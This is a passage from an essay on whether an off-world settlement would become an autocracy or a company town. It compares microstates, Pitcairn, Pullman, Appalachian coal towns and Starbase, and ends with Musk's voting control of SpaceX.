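A Mars colony would share the small size of these states but would lack other things that may have kept them democratic. The sea protects islands from invasion and gives them less reason to keep a large army that could seize power. Carsten Anckar, a Finnish political scientist, concluded in 2008 that the physical fact of being an island contributes to democracy, and Gerring and Zarecki's 3-point difference is consistent with this. Mars would be at least as hard to invade as any island, but its isolation would also keep out traders, tourists and people who might help, who can all reach an island fairly cheaply.

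British rule may also explain part of the record, since many small islands inherited parliaments and courts from Britain, but it can't explain all of it. *Democracy as a Westminster Heritage* followed 54 former British colonies from 1972 and found that 17 had always or nearly always been democracies, 23 had never or almost never been, and 14 fell in between. Colonies that Britain had ruled for a long time were better prepared for democracy, which might help explain the Caribbean record. Those countries had also held elections for years before independence, under officials who could step in if someone refused to give up power. A new off-world colony would have no such practice unless its sponsor planned for it.

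In *Democracy in small states*, Corbett and Veenendaal (2018) tested the usual explanations for democracy on 39 states of under a million people. They found that wealth, ethnic unity, colonial history, party systems and location did not explain well which of these states were democratic. Smallness itself may therefore matter, perhaps through the personal contact that fieldworkers describe. In a review of the book, Moncada notes that small states' leaders can use the language of insiders and outsiders either to strengthen democracy or to silence critics. A Martian leader could just as easily accuse an opponent of siding with Earth.

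Protection by a larger country may be the most important difference between small states and an off-world colony. A small state is easy to capture. In 1995 about thirty mercenaries led by a Frenchman, Bob Denard, seized the Comoros, a country of roughly half a million people, and took its president prisoner. French troops landed, and Denard surrendered within about a week. Palau, the Marshall Islands and the Federated States of Micronesia similarly rely on the United States for their defence. Their good record may show what a tiny democracy can do when a powerful ally discourages coups. A Moon colony could have such an ally nearby, but on Mars thirty armed people could hold power for a year or more before anyone arrived to remove them.

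### How common is autocracy among nation-states?

Comparing a colony's vulnerability with that of existing countries requires a figure for how many of those countries are autocracies. Nord and colleagues, working with the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, so about 51% of states were autocracies. The institute scores countries using thousands of expert assessments. Some cases are close to the line, so the number of autocracies could be between 84 and 105. Fifty-seven of the 92 held multiparty elections that were not free or fair enough to count as democratic.

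Autocracies had a larger share of the world's people than of its countries, about 74% or 6 billion people, because they include several of the most populous countries. Only 7% of people lived in liberal democracies, which have strong courts, legislatures and civil liberties. Forty-four countries were becoming more autocratic and 18 more democratic.

V-Dem leaves out eleven of the twelve countries with under 100,000 people in Veenendaal's table. If all eleven are still democracies, adding them would lower the autocratic share of states to about 48% but would hardly change the share of people living in autocracies.

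About half the world's states are under unaccountable rule, so a Mars settlement with an even chance of becoming an autocracy would be roughly as likely to be one as the average country. But many early settlers would probably come from Western Europe and North America, the only region where every country is still a democracy, and for them an even chance would be a large step down. Democracy is weakening even in that region, since Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, only as an electoral one.

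These percentages are the shares of states that are autocracies now. The chance that a democracy will become an autocracy next year is much lower. A new colony with an appointed commander would count as an autocracy from its first day, so comparing it with the 51% would be of little use until it had existed long enough to hold elections.

### From thousands of people to hundreds

Nauru, the smallest state in Veenendaal's table, had 9,322 people, about thirty times as many as a settlement of 300. Gerring and Zarecki's model would predict a score about 1.5 points lower for the settlement than for Nauru on the 21-point scale, but there is no good reason to trust the model so far outside its data. Microstates have ministries, several employers and families who have lived there for generations, whereas the settlement would probably have one employer and staff who had arrived in the past few years.

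Their people can also leave. Many Pacific states depend on money sent home by emigrants, who can criticise their governments from Auckland or Los Angeles. Islanders who stay can often grow food or catch fish, so a government that controls most of the good jobs still can't starve them. The table compares Pitcairn with typical microstates on the five checks on rulers.

| Check | Pitcairn under Hill, 1832–1838 | Pitcairn before the 1999 complaint | Microstates today |
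|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | Very weak; a few passing ships | Slow and expensive, but many emigrated | Good in most; heavy emigration |
| Voice | Prison or flogging for opponents | Elections for all adults, but strong pressure on victims to stay silent | Elections and easy access to leaders, but pressure to conform |
| Bargaining power of labour | Little sign of any | Strong for boat crews, which helped protect abusers | Mixed; the government is often the main employer |
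| Divided control of essentials | Good; families grew their own food | Good for food; everyone relied on the boat crews for imports | Mixed; gardens and fishing, but many government jobs |
| Outside enforcement | Worked after about five years | Failed for decades | Often available from an ally or former ruler |

Pitcairn is closer in size to an outpost than any microstate is, and its record is less reassuring. Even so, its families owned land and fed themselves under Hill, and the navy visited often enough to expose him. A settler whose supervisor also assigned the bunks and approved the flight home would be more like a worker in a remote company town than a citizen of Nauru.

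## Pullman and the coal towns: when the employer owns the town

A company that is both employer and landlord can dismiss a worker and evict the family at the same time, so a worker who argues with a foreman risks losing the family's home. The company can also reduce real pay without changing wages, by raising the rent or, if it runs the only shop, the price of flour. Many Americans once lived in company towns, where a single employer owned most of the housing and services, and their experience shows how employers used this power and what limited it.

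### George Pullman's model town

George Pullman's company made railway sleeping cars. In 1880 it began building a factory and a town on almost empty prairie outside Chicago, believing that good homes would attract good workers. In *Pullman*, his 1885 study of the town, the economist Richard Ely described neat lawns, brick houses with gas and running water, a library and a theatre. About 7 in every 1,000 residents died each year, compared with 15 in the rest of the district. Pullman expected the town to earn a return of at least 6% a year.

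The company kept ownership of all the land and buildings, so workers could not buy their homes and even churches had to rent. It could end a lease on ten days' notice without giving a reason. It employed three-quarters of the town's workers, and many of the rest worked for firms it had a stake in. Pullman was legally part of a larger village, Hyde Park, but the village's clerk and treasurer were company officers.

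Pullman had more than 8,000 people and no newspaper. A local official told Ely that the company would allow only a newspaper it could influence. A Baptist minister who publicly defended an evicted family soon lost his congregation. When buttons came off his wife's boots, Ely took them to several shoemakers and asked each what he thought of the town. He spent ten days looking for a resident who would criticise it in print under his own name, and found nobody.

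Ely believed Pullman meant well, and called the system "benevolent, well wishing feudalism". But he thought nobody could be trusted with unlimited power, because people abuse it under pressure. Pullman came under such pressure eight years later.

### The strike of 1894

In the depression of 1893, railways cancelled their orders for new cars. The United States Strike Commission's *Pullman Company's Statement* records that the company had been employing 5,816 men at Pullman and had to lay off many of them. The company also cut wages, by an average of about 25% according to the Commission's *The Pullman Strike*, which found that it had not reduced managers' salaries or tenants' rents. The company replied that its decisions as an employer had nothing to do with its decisions as a landlord.

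Pullman's tenants had to live on what was left of their wages after rent. Suppose a mechanic earned $2.50 a day and rented a five-room cottage for $17 a month, both figures that Ely recorded in the 1880s. If he worked 26 days a month, he would have $48 left after rent. If his wages were then cut by 25% and his rent stayed the same, he would have $31.75 left, which is 34% less.

*The Strike at Pullman*, the company's published defence, pointed out that only a third of its shop workers were tenants. The Strike Commission answered that workers stayed in company housing for fear of losing work, because they believed tenants got preference when jobs were short. It also found that rents were 20 to 25% higher than for similar homes nearby, leaving aside the town's appearance and sanitation. Ely had put them at about three-fifths of Chicago's, but the two comparisons probably used different kinds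 of housing. Tenants did get flowerbeds and clean drains for their money, but these did not help them buy food when their wages fell.

The workers struck in May 1894. According to their statement, *The Pullman Strike and Boycott (June, 1894)*, they already owed Pullman $70,000, and the company had dismissed two members of their grievance committee a day after promising them immunity. The company closed the shops and refused arbitration. According to the National Park Service's *The Strike of 1894*, it could wait because railways were still paying to lease its existing cars.

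The American Railway Union then refused to handle Pullman cars nationwide. Railway managers encouraged staff to hitch those cars to mail trains, so that the boycott would delay the mail and give the federal government a reason to intervene. A federal court ordered the union to stop, and President Grover Cleveland sent troops without the consent of the governor of Illinois. Dozens of people died in the fighting. The authorities jailed the union's leaders, and the boycott collapsed in July. The United States Strike Commission's *Losses and Crimes During the Pullman Dispute* estimated that some 3,100 Pullman employees had lost at least $350,000 in wages, or about $113 each.

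The company made little effort to evict strikers or collect their overdue rent, since it could outlast them without doing either. Outside authorities had the power to intervene in Pullman in 1894, but the federal government used that power against the workers.

### How a court broke up the town

The Illinois attorney general sued the Pullman company, and in October 1898 the state's Supreme Court ruled against the company by four votes to three in *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*. The company's charter let it make railway cars and own whatever land that business needed. The majority held that it did not need a town, because private builders and shopkeepers would have served thousands of workers so close to Chicago. They added that a town owned entirely by one corporation was "incompatible with the theory and spirit of our institutions".

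George Pullman controlled the town until he died in 1897. The company sold most of it in 1907 and gave residents the first chance to buy.

The ruling would be a weak precedent against a company town on Mars. The majority accepted that companies running mines and sawmills in remote places might have to house their workers because nobody else would. The dissenting judges saw no difference in principle between a sawmill's twenty cottages and Pullman's 2,200 homes. A Martian settlement would fit the exception for remote places better than any mine. Most American companies can also now incorporate for any lawful purpose, so opponents could rarely argue that a company's charter was too narrow to let it own a town.

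### Debt and the company store

Coal companies often built towns because their mines were far from anywhere else. Boyd's *The Company Town* reports that in the early 1920s, 65 to 80% of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20% in most of the Midwest. The economist Price Fishback found that companies usually let someone else supply the housing if they could. *Offworld 'company towns' are the wrong way to settle the solar system* (Weinersmith and Weinersmith, 2023), an extract from the book *A City on Mars*, cites this as evidence that employers did not generally set out to control people through their homes.

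Company stores had a worse reputation. New America's *Sixteen Tons of Moon Rock* (2019) cites Merle Travis's 1947 song about a miner who can't die because he owes his soul to the company store. Companies often advanced wages as scrip, a private currency or credit for use at the store. If the store's prices were high enough, a miner might never clear his debt and so never be free to leave.

The accusation had some basis. In the 1910 census, many mines reported that they spent more than they earned from coal and survived on sales to their own workers. A 1913 article found that companies marked up the blasting powder they sold to miners by an average of 62%.

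Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, argued that competition limited such abuses. A mine that overcharged its workers would have to offer higher wages or lose them to the mine down the road. Miners would therefore compare the whole package of pay, prices and housing. Boyd reports that the United States Coal Commission, a federal inquiry, surveyed stores in 1922. It found that food cost 4.2% more at company stores than at independent ones in southern West Virginia, and 7% more in Alabama. He summarises Fishback's conclusions as follows:

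- The 4.2% gap was probably the most that company stores could charge for their convenient location, and higher wages partly made up for it.
- Companies seldom let a miner's debt run for more than two weeks. Most miners lost no more than 60% of their pay to deductions for scrip.
- Rents were about the same as in independent towns.
- Companies that provided flush toilets and similar sanitation paid about 3.4% less, as one would expect if miners were weighing up the whole package.

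This is good evidence that debt did not usually trap miners, although a man who had 60% of his pay deducted before he received it can't have felt very independent. Fishback also found that conditions varied with how badly employers needed workers.

Boyd compared whole mining districts. Food cost up to 15% less in districts with few company towns, such as those in Illinois and Ohio, and real incomes in Illinois were about 70% higher. He concluded that miners moved easily between mines in the same district but not between districts. If so, comparing two stores in one valley might not reveal whether everyone there was underpaid. But Boyd's price index covers only food, and the Illinois miners' strong union could explain much of the income gap. He agrees with Fishback that company towns were less exploitative than many writers have assumed.

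### Evictions and private guards

We can learn little from prices in an ordinary week about what companies did when miners organised. Boyd notes that leases usually allowed eviction at five days' notice. Some also let the company enter the house and control the roads leading to it. Companies commonly used these powers to evict strikers.

Coal companies also hired armed men. In May 1920, agents of the Baldwin-Felts detective agency evicted the families of union miners from company houses at Matewan, West Virginia. The agents then got into a gunfight with the local police chief and armed miners, in which seven agents, two miners and the town's mayor died. In nearby Logan County, coal companies paid for sheriff's deputies who kept union organisers out.

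Miners evicted from company houses could live in tents. Before a 1913 strike in Colorado, the union rented land near the mines, and it housed thousands of strikers and their families there through the winter. In April 1914 National Guardsmen and company guards attacked the camp at Ludlow, and about twenty people died, including eleven children. By then the tents had kept the strike going for seven months after the companies took back their houses. To shelter evicted strikers on Mars, a union would need a spare pressurised habitat with its own air supply.

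A miner who disliked his employer could usually leave without much trouble, which Hirschman calls "exit", but he took a serious risk if he stayed and organised, which is a form of what Hirschman calls "voice". The average miner may therefore have been paid fairly even while union members were afraid.

### Free speech in a privately owned town

In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court limited what the owner of a town could forbid. The Gulf Shipbuilding Corporation owned Chickasaw, a suburb of Mobile, including its streets and shops. Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, was handing out religious literature near the post office when she learned that she needed the company's permission and would not get it. She refused to leave. A deputy sheriff paid by the company arrested her, and an Alabama court convicted her of trespass.

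Alabama argued that the company could control people in its town as a homeowner controls guests. The Supreme Court disagreed, five to three, and overturned the conviction. Justice Hugo Black wrote that "ownership does not always mean absolute dominion", and that the more owners open their property to the public for their own advantage, the more limits they must accept on their rights. He added that people in company towns were citizens like any others and needed uncensored information to make decisions.

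The ruling is encouraging for settlers, but it has gaps. It stopped the state from punishing Marsh, but it did not stop a company from dismissing a worker who said the same things. Chickasaw was also open to anyone who turned off the highway, and the Court accepted that the company had the right to close the whole town to the public. A habitat behind an airlock might count as closed, although Black's point about residents would still apply. The Court has since refused to extend the ruling to shopping centres. Settlers might also have to rely on lawyers and judges back on Earth, a problem Marsh did not face.

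| Check | Pullman, 1880–1898 | Southern Appalachian coal towns, about 1900–1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | Good in normal years, with Chicago a short train ride away; weak in the depression | Good between nearby mines; weaker between districts |
| Voice | Very weak; no newspaper, and fear of the company | Weak; unions and strikes, but eviction for strikers |
| Bargaining power of labour | Some for skilled workers in good years; little in 1894 | Rose and fell with the demand for miners |
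| Divided control of essentials | Very weak; one owner for homes, shop buildings and utilities | Weak; some independent stores within reach |
| Outside enforcement | Federal troops helped defeat the strike; a state court later broke up the town | Unreliable; some local deputies were in the companies' pay |

### The Weinersmiths' warning and a reply

Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, devote a chapter of *A City on Mars* to the danger that a space settlement would become a company town. Skran (2024) answers the book chapter by chapter in *Critique of "A City on Mars" and Other Writings Opposing Space Settlement*, published in a journal of the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement.

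The Weinersmiths worry about economic collapse as well as oppression. A company town usually has one profitable business, and on Earth people leave if it fails. Evacuating thousands of people from Mars would be far harder, and some might no longer be physically able to live on Earth. The Weinersmiths suggest that a settlement could start with an employee union, but note that Musk and Bezos are known for running non-union companies. The Weinersmiths would rather wait until a settlement could be large and economically varied from the beginning.

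People who disagreed with the Weinersmiths mostly told them that a settlement with a bad reputation would struggle to recruit. The Weinersmiths replied that a settlement might restrict communication with Earth so that nobody there found out.

Skran concedes that a company would have more control over a space settlement than over any company town on Earth, and that in some times and places people would suffer because they could not change jobs. But he expects early settlements to stay close to Earth and under its governments' control, and he thinks the risk there would be no greater than in Texas, where SpaceX has since acquired its own town, Starbase. He also expects other kinds of ownership, such as settlements that belong to their workers or that sell shares to residents, as a block of flats might.

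He proposes that every Mars settlement provide uncensored links to Earth and to other settlements, and set aside a bond to pay for any unhappy newcomer to leave. A separate company would own the large stations that carried people between the planets. He thinks that with the links and the bond, workers would not need unions to protect their rights.

The bond is a good idea because it would give settlers something like the coal miner's freedom to quit. But it would work only if someone outside the company held the money and ships had seats to sell. If 1,000 settlers wanted to leave and ships had room for 100 of them every 26 months, the last group would depart 19.5 years after the first. Skran also doubts that authoritarian governments would adopt such rules. Unions help workers who want to stay and change how a company is run, but his proposals would do little for settlers who wanted to do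 that on Mars.

### If nobody else is hiring

Economists have a simple model of how an employer sets wages when workers have few alternatives. To attract one more worker, a company has to raise its wage slightly and pay the higher wage to everyone. Let *w* be the wage, *v* the value of what an extra worker produces, and *e* the percentage by which the workforce grows when pay rises by 1%. The extra worker costs the company *w*(1 + 1/*e*). To maximize profit, the company hires until that cost equals *v*, so it pays *w* = *v* × *e*/(1 + *e*).

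If workers readily move to whoever pays more, and *e* is 9, for example, they receive 90% of the value of their work. If *e* is 1, they receive half, and if it is 0.25, a fifth. In a settlement with one employer and no ship home, *e* would be close to zero, and the company could pay as little as it took to keep people alive and working.

Zach Weinersmith has pointed out that even a remote West Virginia coal town had a train out, while other settlements on Mars might not have enough oxygen to take in extra people. Competing employers could also collude. The Strike Commission's conclusions, in Teaching American History's *Report on the Chicago Strike*, describe 24 railways in Chicago that had stopped competing for switchmen and had in effect become one employer. Three or four companies on Mars could easily make a similar agreement.

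If competition and the chance to leave were what restrained coal companies, a colony with neither would be dangerous even under a well-meaning owner. Pullman and the coal towns support this view. George Pullman wanted to improve his workers' lives, yet his tenants ended up in debt and afraid to speak. Chicago's employers were nearby, but few were hiring in the depression. Coal companies had a far worse reputation, but their stores charged only a little more than independent ones. Both cases fit Fishback's finding that workers did better when employers were short of labour.

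The owner's intentions would probably matter more on Mars than on Earth, because little else would restrain the company. But settlers could not verify those intentions before leaving or count on them to last.

### Borrowing the fare

Debt could be a greater problem on Mars than it was in the coal towns. A miner's debt to the company store was usually small enough for the company to deduct from his next pay, and he could leave town without repaying it. A settler who borrowed the fare would arrive owing years of income, perhaps to the company that also set the wages, rent and price of air. According to Scientific American, governments might have no way to enforce the law there except by stopping supply missions, which could kill everyone in the colony.

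A company that sets rent and air charges can keep a settler in debt longer without changing the loan agreement. Suppose a settler owes $200,000, roughly the target price Musk gave in 2016 for a ticket to Mars, at 5% interest. If the settler has $25,000 a year left after living costs, repaying the loan takes about ten and a half years. If the company raises rent and air charges by $10,000 a year, repayment takes about twenty-two and a half years. If it raises them by $15,000, the settler can pay only the interest and never reduces the debt.

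Since 1867, American law has banned forcing people to work off a debt. But a company that lent settlers money and had the only ships home would not need to force anyone, because settlers would have to keep earning to pay for their air. Borrowing from a bank unconnected to the company would help a little, since the bank would want the settler's wages to be high enough to repay the loan. A fixed price for housing and air until the loan was repaid would help more, if a court on Earth could enforce it against the company's assets there.

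### When workers are hard to replace

The best reason to expect better treatment on Mars is that workers there would be very expensive to replace. In 1894 the railways brought in strikebreakers within days. A Martian company that dismissed a life-support engineer just after a launch opportunity might wait almost three years for a replacement to arrive, and would have to pay for the training and the flight. In the meantime, a mistake by someone less experienced could destroy the habitat. The engineer would therefore have a lot of bargaining power, even with no other employer on the planet.

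Settlers would have most of this power if they acted together, but a company on Mars might outlast a strike, as Pullman did. It would still earn money from its launch and satellite business on Earth, as Pullman did from cars it had already leased out, and the strikers would depend on life-support machinery they had stopped maintaining.

High replacement costs would also give the company a reason to stop people from leaving. If losing an engineer costs $10 million, a manager will be tempted to say the ships home are full when they aren't. Colonial planters had also paid for their servants' passage, and some kept them longer by extending their contracts.

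Scarce workers would therefore probably be safe from starvation wages and sudden dismissal, but they might still be unable to leave or criticise the company. Their town could be a lot like Pullman in 1884, with good housing, low death rates and no newspaper.

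## Starbase and SpaceX: a founder's control over a town and a company

Starbase, a small city on the Texas coast near the Mexican border, is the closest anyone planning to settle Mars has come to building a company town. It is where SpaceX builds and launches Starship, the rocket it hopes will take people to Mars. Starbase has an elected government, unlike Pullman, which company managers ran, but most of its voters depend on SpaceX for their pay.

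### How a launch site became a city

On 3 May 2025, residents voted 212 to 6 to turn the settlement beside the launch site into a city. Most of the 283 eligible voters worked for SpaceX or lived with someone who did, and the company owned most of the land. Voters also elected a mayor and two commissioners, all of whom had ties to SpaceX and ran unopposed.

The 97% majority in Starbase may have been sincere, though it would look suspicious in a national election, since people who move to a launch site to work on rockets probably want a city that helps launch them. The vote doesn't show what would happen if the residents and the company disagreed. SpaceX can also influence elections without telling anyone how to vote, because it decides whom to hire and whom to rent its houses to. A resident who lost a job and a company house would probably have to move away, and would then lose the right to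 vote there.

Texas cities like Starbase can tax property, decide what people may build and force owners to sell land for public purposes. Within weeks of the vote, the city warned some owners that its zoning plan might stop them from using their property as they had been. State lawmakers also gave Starbase a role in closing the highway and the public beach for launches, which had been the county's job.

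Starbase is now setting up a court. In *Elon Musk's Texas city Starbase staffing up to build its own government*, Koithan (2026) reported in September that the city of about 500 people, mostly SpaceX employees, was looking for a part-time judge, a clerk and a prosecutor. City courts in Texas handle minor offences, usually by imposing fines, so a Starbase judge could not jail a critic for years. People convicted there could also appeal to a county court. But the city commission would normally appoint the judge, so a resident in a dispute with SpaceX might reasonably want the case heard somewhere else.

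Starbase is also seeking more land. Leaños (2026), in *Elon Musk's Starbase wants to expand in south Texas*, described landowners and activists who worried about the effect on the environment. Ardary (2026), in *SpaceX plans $24 billion data center on land Brownsville removed from city limits*, reported that Brownsville, a neighbouring city of nearly 200,000 people, removed a site from its limits earlier in 2026 at SpaceX's request. The site has moved from a city where SpaceX was one interest among many into Starbase, where the company wants to build a data centre and a gas-fired power plant.

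### Two votes on the same project

SpaceX has asked Starbase for a property tax break on this project, which it expects to cost $24 billion at first. The city commission has scheduled a public hearing for 9 December 2026. Greenwood (2026), in *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives*, reported that two of the commission's three members work for SpaceX. Bobby Peden, the mayor, is the company's vice president for testing and launches in Texas, and Jordan Buss is its senior director of environment, health and safety. The third member, Lois Wallace, runs clinical trials for a pharmaceutical company.

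Texas law requires an official who gets more than a tenth of their income from a company to disclose it and abstain from votes that would specially affect that company. Officials don't have to abstain if most members of the body disclose similar interests, because otherwise nobody might be left to vote. If only one member of Starbase's commission worked for SpaceX, that member would have to abstain, but two employees make a majority, so both can vote once they disclose their interests.

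The public notice for the hearing does not give the size or length of the tax break. Marigny (2026), in *Cameron County rejects SpaceX tax break request*, reported from the company's application to the county that the project's estimated taxable value in its first year is $13.8 billion. For every 10 cents of tax per $100 of value that Starbase gave up, it would lose $13.8 million a year, or about $27,600 per resident. Peden and Buss may believe that the project is worth the tax break, but if they changed their minds, opposing it would mean voting against their employer.

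SpaceX made a similar request to Cameron County, which contains both Starbase and Brownsville and has more than 400,000 people. *Texas county blocks tax break for SpaceX data center* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the company wanted to pay no county property tax on the project for ten years. On 17 November the county's commissioners voted 3–2 against taking the request further, although the application promised about 500 permanent jobs and 5,550 in construction. One of the two who voted in favour said he had only wanted to see the figures first.

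The county vote shows why the makeup of the electorate matters. SpaceX is a big employer in Cameron County, but commissioners there can lose its support and still win an election, which would be very hard in Starbase. The comparison is incomplete until Starbase votes, and the county did not stop the project, since SpaceX can still build it and pay the tax.

### Which outside checks have worked

State and federal law still apply in Starbase, but their record of restraining SpaceX is mixed. The day before the county vote, the Texas environmental agency gave the project a permit for 35 gas turbines. The governor had ordered a pause on such permits in September while the grid operator studied the effect of data centres, but the agency resumed its reviews after learning that the operator had the information it needed. Edwards notes that the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, promised during her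 campaign to halt data-centre approvals until Texans had "real protections". The company's plans therefore depend partly on an election in which its employees are a tiny minority of voters.

Federal safety regulators have stopped launches. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded Starship after its first full test destroyed much of the launch pad in April 2023, and listed 63 things to fix. Starship did not fly again for seven months. Fines have been a weaker check. In 2024 the Environmental Protection Agency fined SpaceX about $148,000 for releasing launch-pad water without the proper permit, a trivial sum for a company of its size.

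Employees who criticised Musk got less help. In 2022 SpaceX fired several workers who had organised an open letter about his public behaviour. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers who act together, accused the company in 2024 of firing them illegally. SpaceX sued, arguing that the agency's structure was unconstitutional, and in August 2025 a federal appeals court kept the agency's case on hold. More than three years after the letter, no judge had ruled on whether the firings were legal.

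Ordinary residents can also go to court. ABC News' *Louisiana residents sue to unwind SpaceX tax deal* (2026) reports that three people and a nonprofit sued officials of Vermilion Parish, Louisiana, for allegedly breaking open-meeting rules in their dealings with SpaceX. A suit like this needs a public record, a lawyer and a judge whom the company doesn't employ. Reporters also need access to information. Greenwood could identify the commissioners' employer from the city's website, and the people of Starbase can read her article without anyone's permission.

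Starbase residents' best protection is probably that they can leave easily. Brownsville is about 20 miles away by road, and an engineer who resigns in the morning can be there by lunchtime unless the road is closed for a launch. Most of the site's workers must already live outside Starbase, because SpaceX told the county that by 2024 it employed or contracted more than 3,400 people there, several times the city's population.

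### Who can remove Musk?

Musk's control of SpaceX is much more secure than SpaceX's control of Starbase. The company sold shares to the public in June 2026, and its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how he would keep control. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk holds nearly all the Class B shares, which carry ten.

Musk had 85.1% of the votes before the share sale. Afterwards he had 84.4% counting shares he had the option to buy, or 82.4% without them. The second figure fell to 82.3% when the banks running the sale took up all the extra shares available to them, as SpaceX later announced. Yet he has only about 40% of the shares owned outright, which exclude those he has still to earn.

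Musk has about 92% of the Class B votes. Class B shareholders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has most of those votes too. Only a Class B vote can remove him from his jobs.

Nasdaq normally requires a company to have a majority of independent directors and to let only independent directors set executives' pay. It exempts "controlled companies", in which one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX's board considers five of its eight members independent, but the company plans to use the exemption for its pay committee. One member of that committee, Antonio Gracias, runs an investment firm that leases computing equipment to SpaceX's AI business under contracts worth about $20 billion. He may judge Musk's pay well, but he has a lot of money at stake in his relationship with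 the company.

Shareholders can sue the directors on SpaceX's behalf only if together they hold at least 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price of $135. Shareholders also give up the right to a jury, and they can't bring a class action unless the company agrees.

### Votes from a colony that doesn't exist

In January 2026 SpaceX's board granted Musk a billion more Class B shares, which he can keep only if the company establishes a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. The number he keeps also depends on SpaceX's stock market value, with a fifteenth of the shares tied to each of 15 targets from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. If SpaceX met every target, including the colony, and had as many shares as it has now, the award would be worth about $570 billion.

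Musk can already vote these shares. They carry 10 billion votes, while all the Class A shares carry about 7.4 billion. Even without them, he would now control SpaceX with about 79% of the votes. But they would matter if he sold his other shares, because Class B shares normally become Class A shares when their owner sells them. On the prospectus's figures, Musk could sell every share he has already earned and still hold about two-thirds of the Class B votes through the Mars award alone. That would let him choose most of the board and prevent anyone from dismissing him. The award has this effect as long as he keeps his job, even if nobody goes to Mars.

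The award gives Musk no right to govern Mars, and the conditions described in the prospectus concern only the colony's permanence and size. His pay does not depend on whether the million inhabitants can vote, leave or survive without supplies from Earth. The award gives him a strong reason to attract settlers, which could help them, but he would also have a reason to discourage people from going home when the colony was close to its target.

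The award also requires Musk, who is 55, to still be working for SpaceX when the board certifies that a million people live on Mars, a milestone that is decades away. He may well never collect the award, so the votes could be the only thing he gets from it.

### The case against permanent control, and the case for it

In *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, Davis (2026) calls SpaceX the most extreme example of a trend in which founders sell shares to the public but permanently keep uncontested control. He describes Musk as the company's "dictator-for-life". Many of the people affected never chose to invest, because index funds buy the shares automatically for tens of millions of pension savers.

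"Dictator" is too strong a word for someone whose shareholders can sell and whose engineers can work for a competitor. The "for life" part of Davis's description is better supported, and the arrangement could even outlast Musk. The company's rules let Class B shares keep their ten votes when they pass to family members or certain trusts. ProMarket, a publication on competition and corporate power, points out that control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever manages his trusts, and that the prospectus does not name them. Settlers who signed up because they admired Musk might end up working for someone they had never heard of.

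*Top IPO, Weak Governance*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains the danger for investors with a simple calculation. Suppose a decision would give Musk a private benefit *B* but cost the company *L*. If he owns a fraction *α* of the shares, he bears only *αL* of the loss, so he gains whenever *L* is less than *B*/*α*. With 40% of the shares, he would gain even if the decision cost SpaceX almost $2.50 for every dollar it brought him, and with 4%, even if it cost the company almost $25.

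Musk's financial interests would protect settlers less than they protect shareholders. He shares in any loss to the company, but a hardship that falls only on settlers, such as longer shifts or smaller rooms, does not reduce the value of his shares and may increase it. He would have a financial reason to prevent bad treatment only if it led to accidents, lawsuits or a shortage of recruits, though he might care about the settlers anyway.

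Musk says he needs this control to protect the mission. In a post reproduced in Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains why he cannot be fired from SpaceX* (2026), he wrote that he had to keep the company focused on "making life multiplanetary" and not on quarterly bonuses. According to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, supporters argue that a board able to dismiss him after a bad year might abandon projects that take decades. Even the Harvard article accepts that shareholders are lucky to have him in charge now.

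This defence also has some force for settlers. A colony that relied on cargo from Earth would be in serious trouble if investors cancelled the next few flights to improve the year's profits. A founder who cared about Mars and could not be outvoted might keep sending ships at a loss. Settlers would then depend on the founder's unchecked power for their food, which would be uncomfortable but better than going without.

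But the argument supports a long period of control more than a permanent one. In an interview in July, quoted by Webull, Musk said that by "long term" he meant five to ten years. A rule that gave him ten votes a share for ten years, and then let the other shareholders decide whether to renew it, would cover that period. A Mars colony would take longer, so he could reasonably ask for a longer term. Neither temporary nor permanent control would protect the mission from an heir who thought Mars was a waste of money. A legally binding fund for supply flights, run by trustees outside SpaceX, would protect settlers from both impatient investors and such an heir.

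### When control of a company becomes rule over people

Musk's votes allow him to decide who runs SpaceX, but they give him no authority over the people who fly on its rockets. If NASA built a lunar base and bought seats on Starship, SpaceX would provide the transport, and Musk would have little or no say over the crew's daily life. He might still have influence if SpaceX were the crew's only way home.

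Whoever controlled SpaceX would also rule the settlers if the company owned what they needed to live and no one could overrule its decisions. A Starbase employee who annoys the company might lose a job and a house, but would still have air, could buy food from someone else and could hire a lawyer in Brownsville. On Mars, a dismissed employee might have no wages to pay for air and no seat on a ship for two years. The company could exert this control by enforcing a lease, without declaring itself a government.

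SpaceX's business model makes this more likely. The company makes about 80% of Starship itself and lists "end-to-end operational control" among its strengths. Working in-house has helped it build rockets faster and more cheaply than its rivals. A settlement built on the same principle would probably have one organisation running the air plant, the power station, the housing and the ships, because that would be quicker than negotiating with four. A SpaceX engineer would see Cockell's proposals for dividing up the oxygen supply as needlessly expensive.

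Complaining to head office worked for the Cape farmers, but it would be little use against anything Musk had approved, because he elects SpaceX's board.

The table compares Starbase with a hypothetical town on Mars that SpaceX owns in the same way. The second column describes that town without the protections that Cockell and others suggest.

| Check | Starbase, 2025–2026 | A SpaceX-owned town on Mars |
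|---|---|---|
| Exit | Good; a road to other towns and employers, with closures for launches | Very weak; company ships about every 26 months |
| Voice | Elections and outside press, but most voters depend on the company | Possible elections, but the company could control homes and communications |
| Bargaining power of labour | Good for skilled engineers individually; little protection for critics | Strong while skilled people are hard to replace |
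| Divided control of essentials | Mixed; company housing, but other suppliers within reach | Very weak; one owner for air, power, homes and transport |
| Outside enforcement | Available from county, state and federal bodies, with mixed results | Slow on Mars itself, but possible against the company's assets on Earth |

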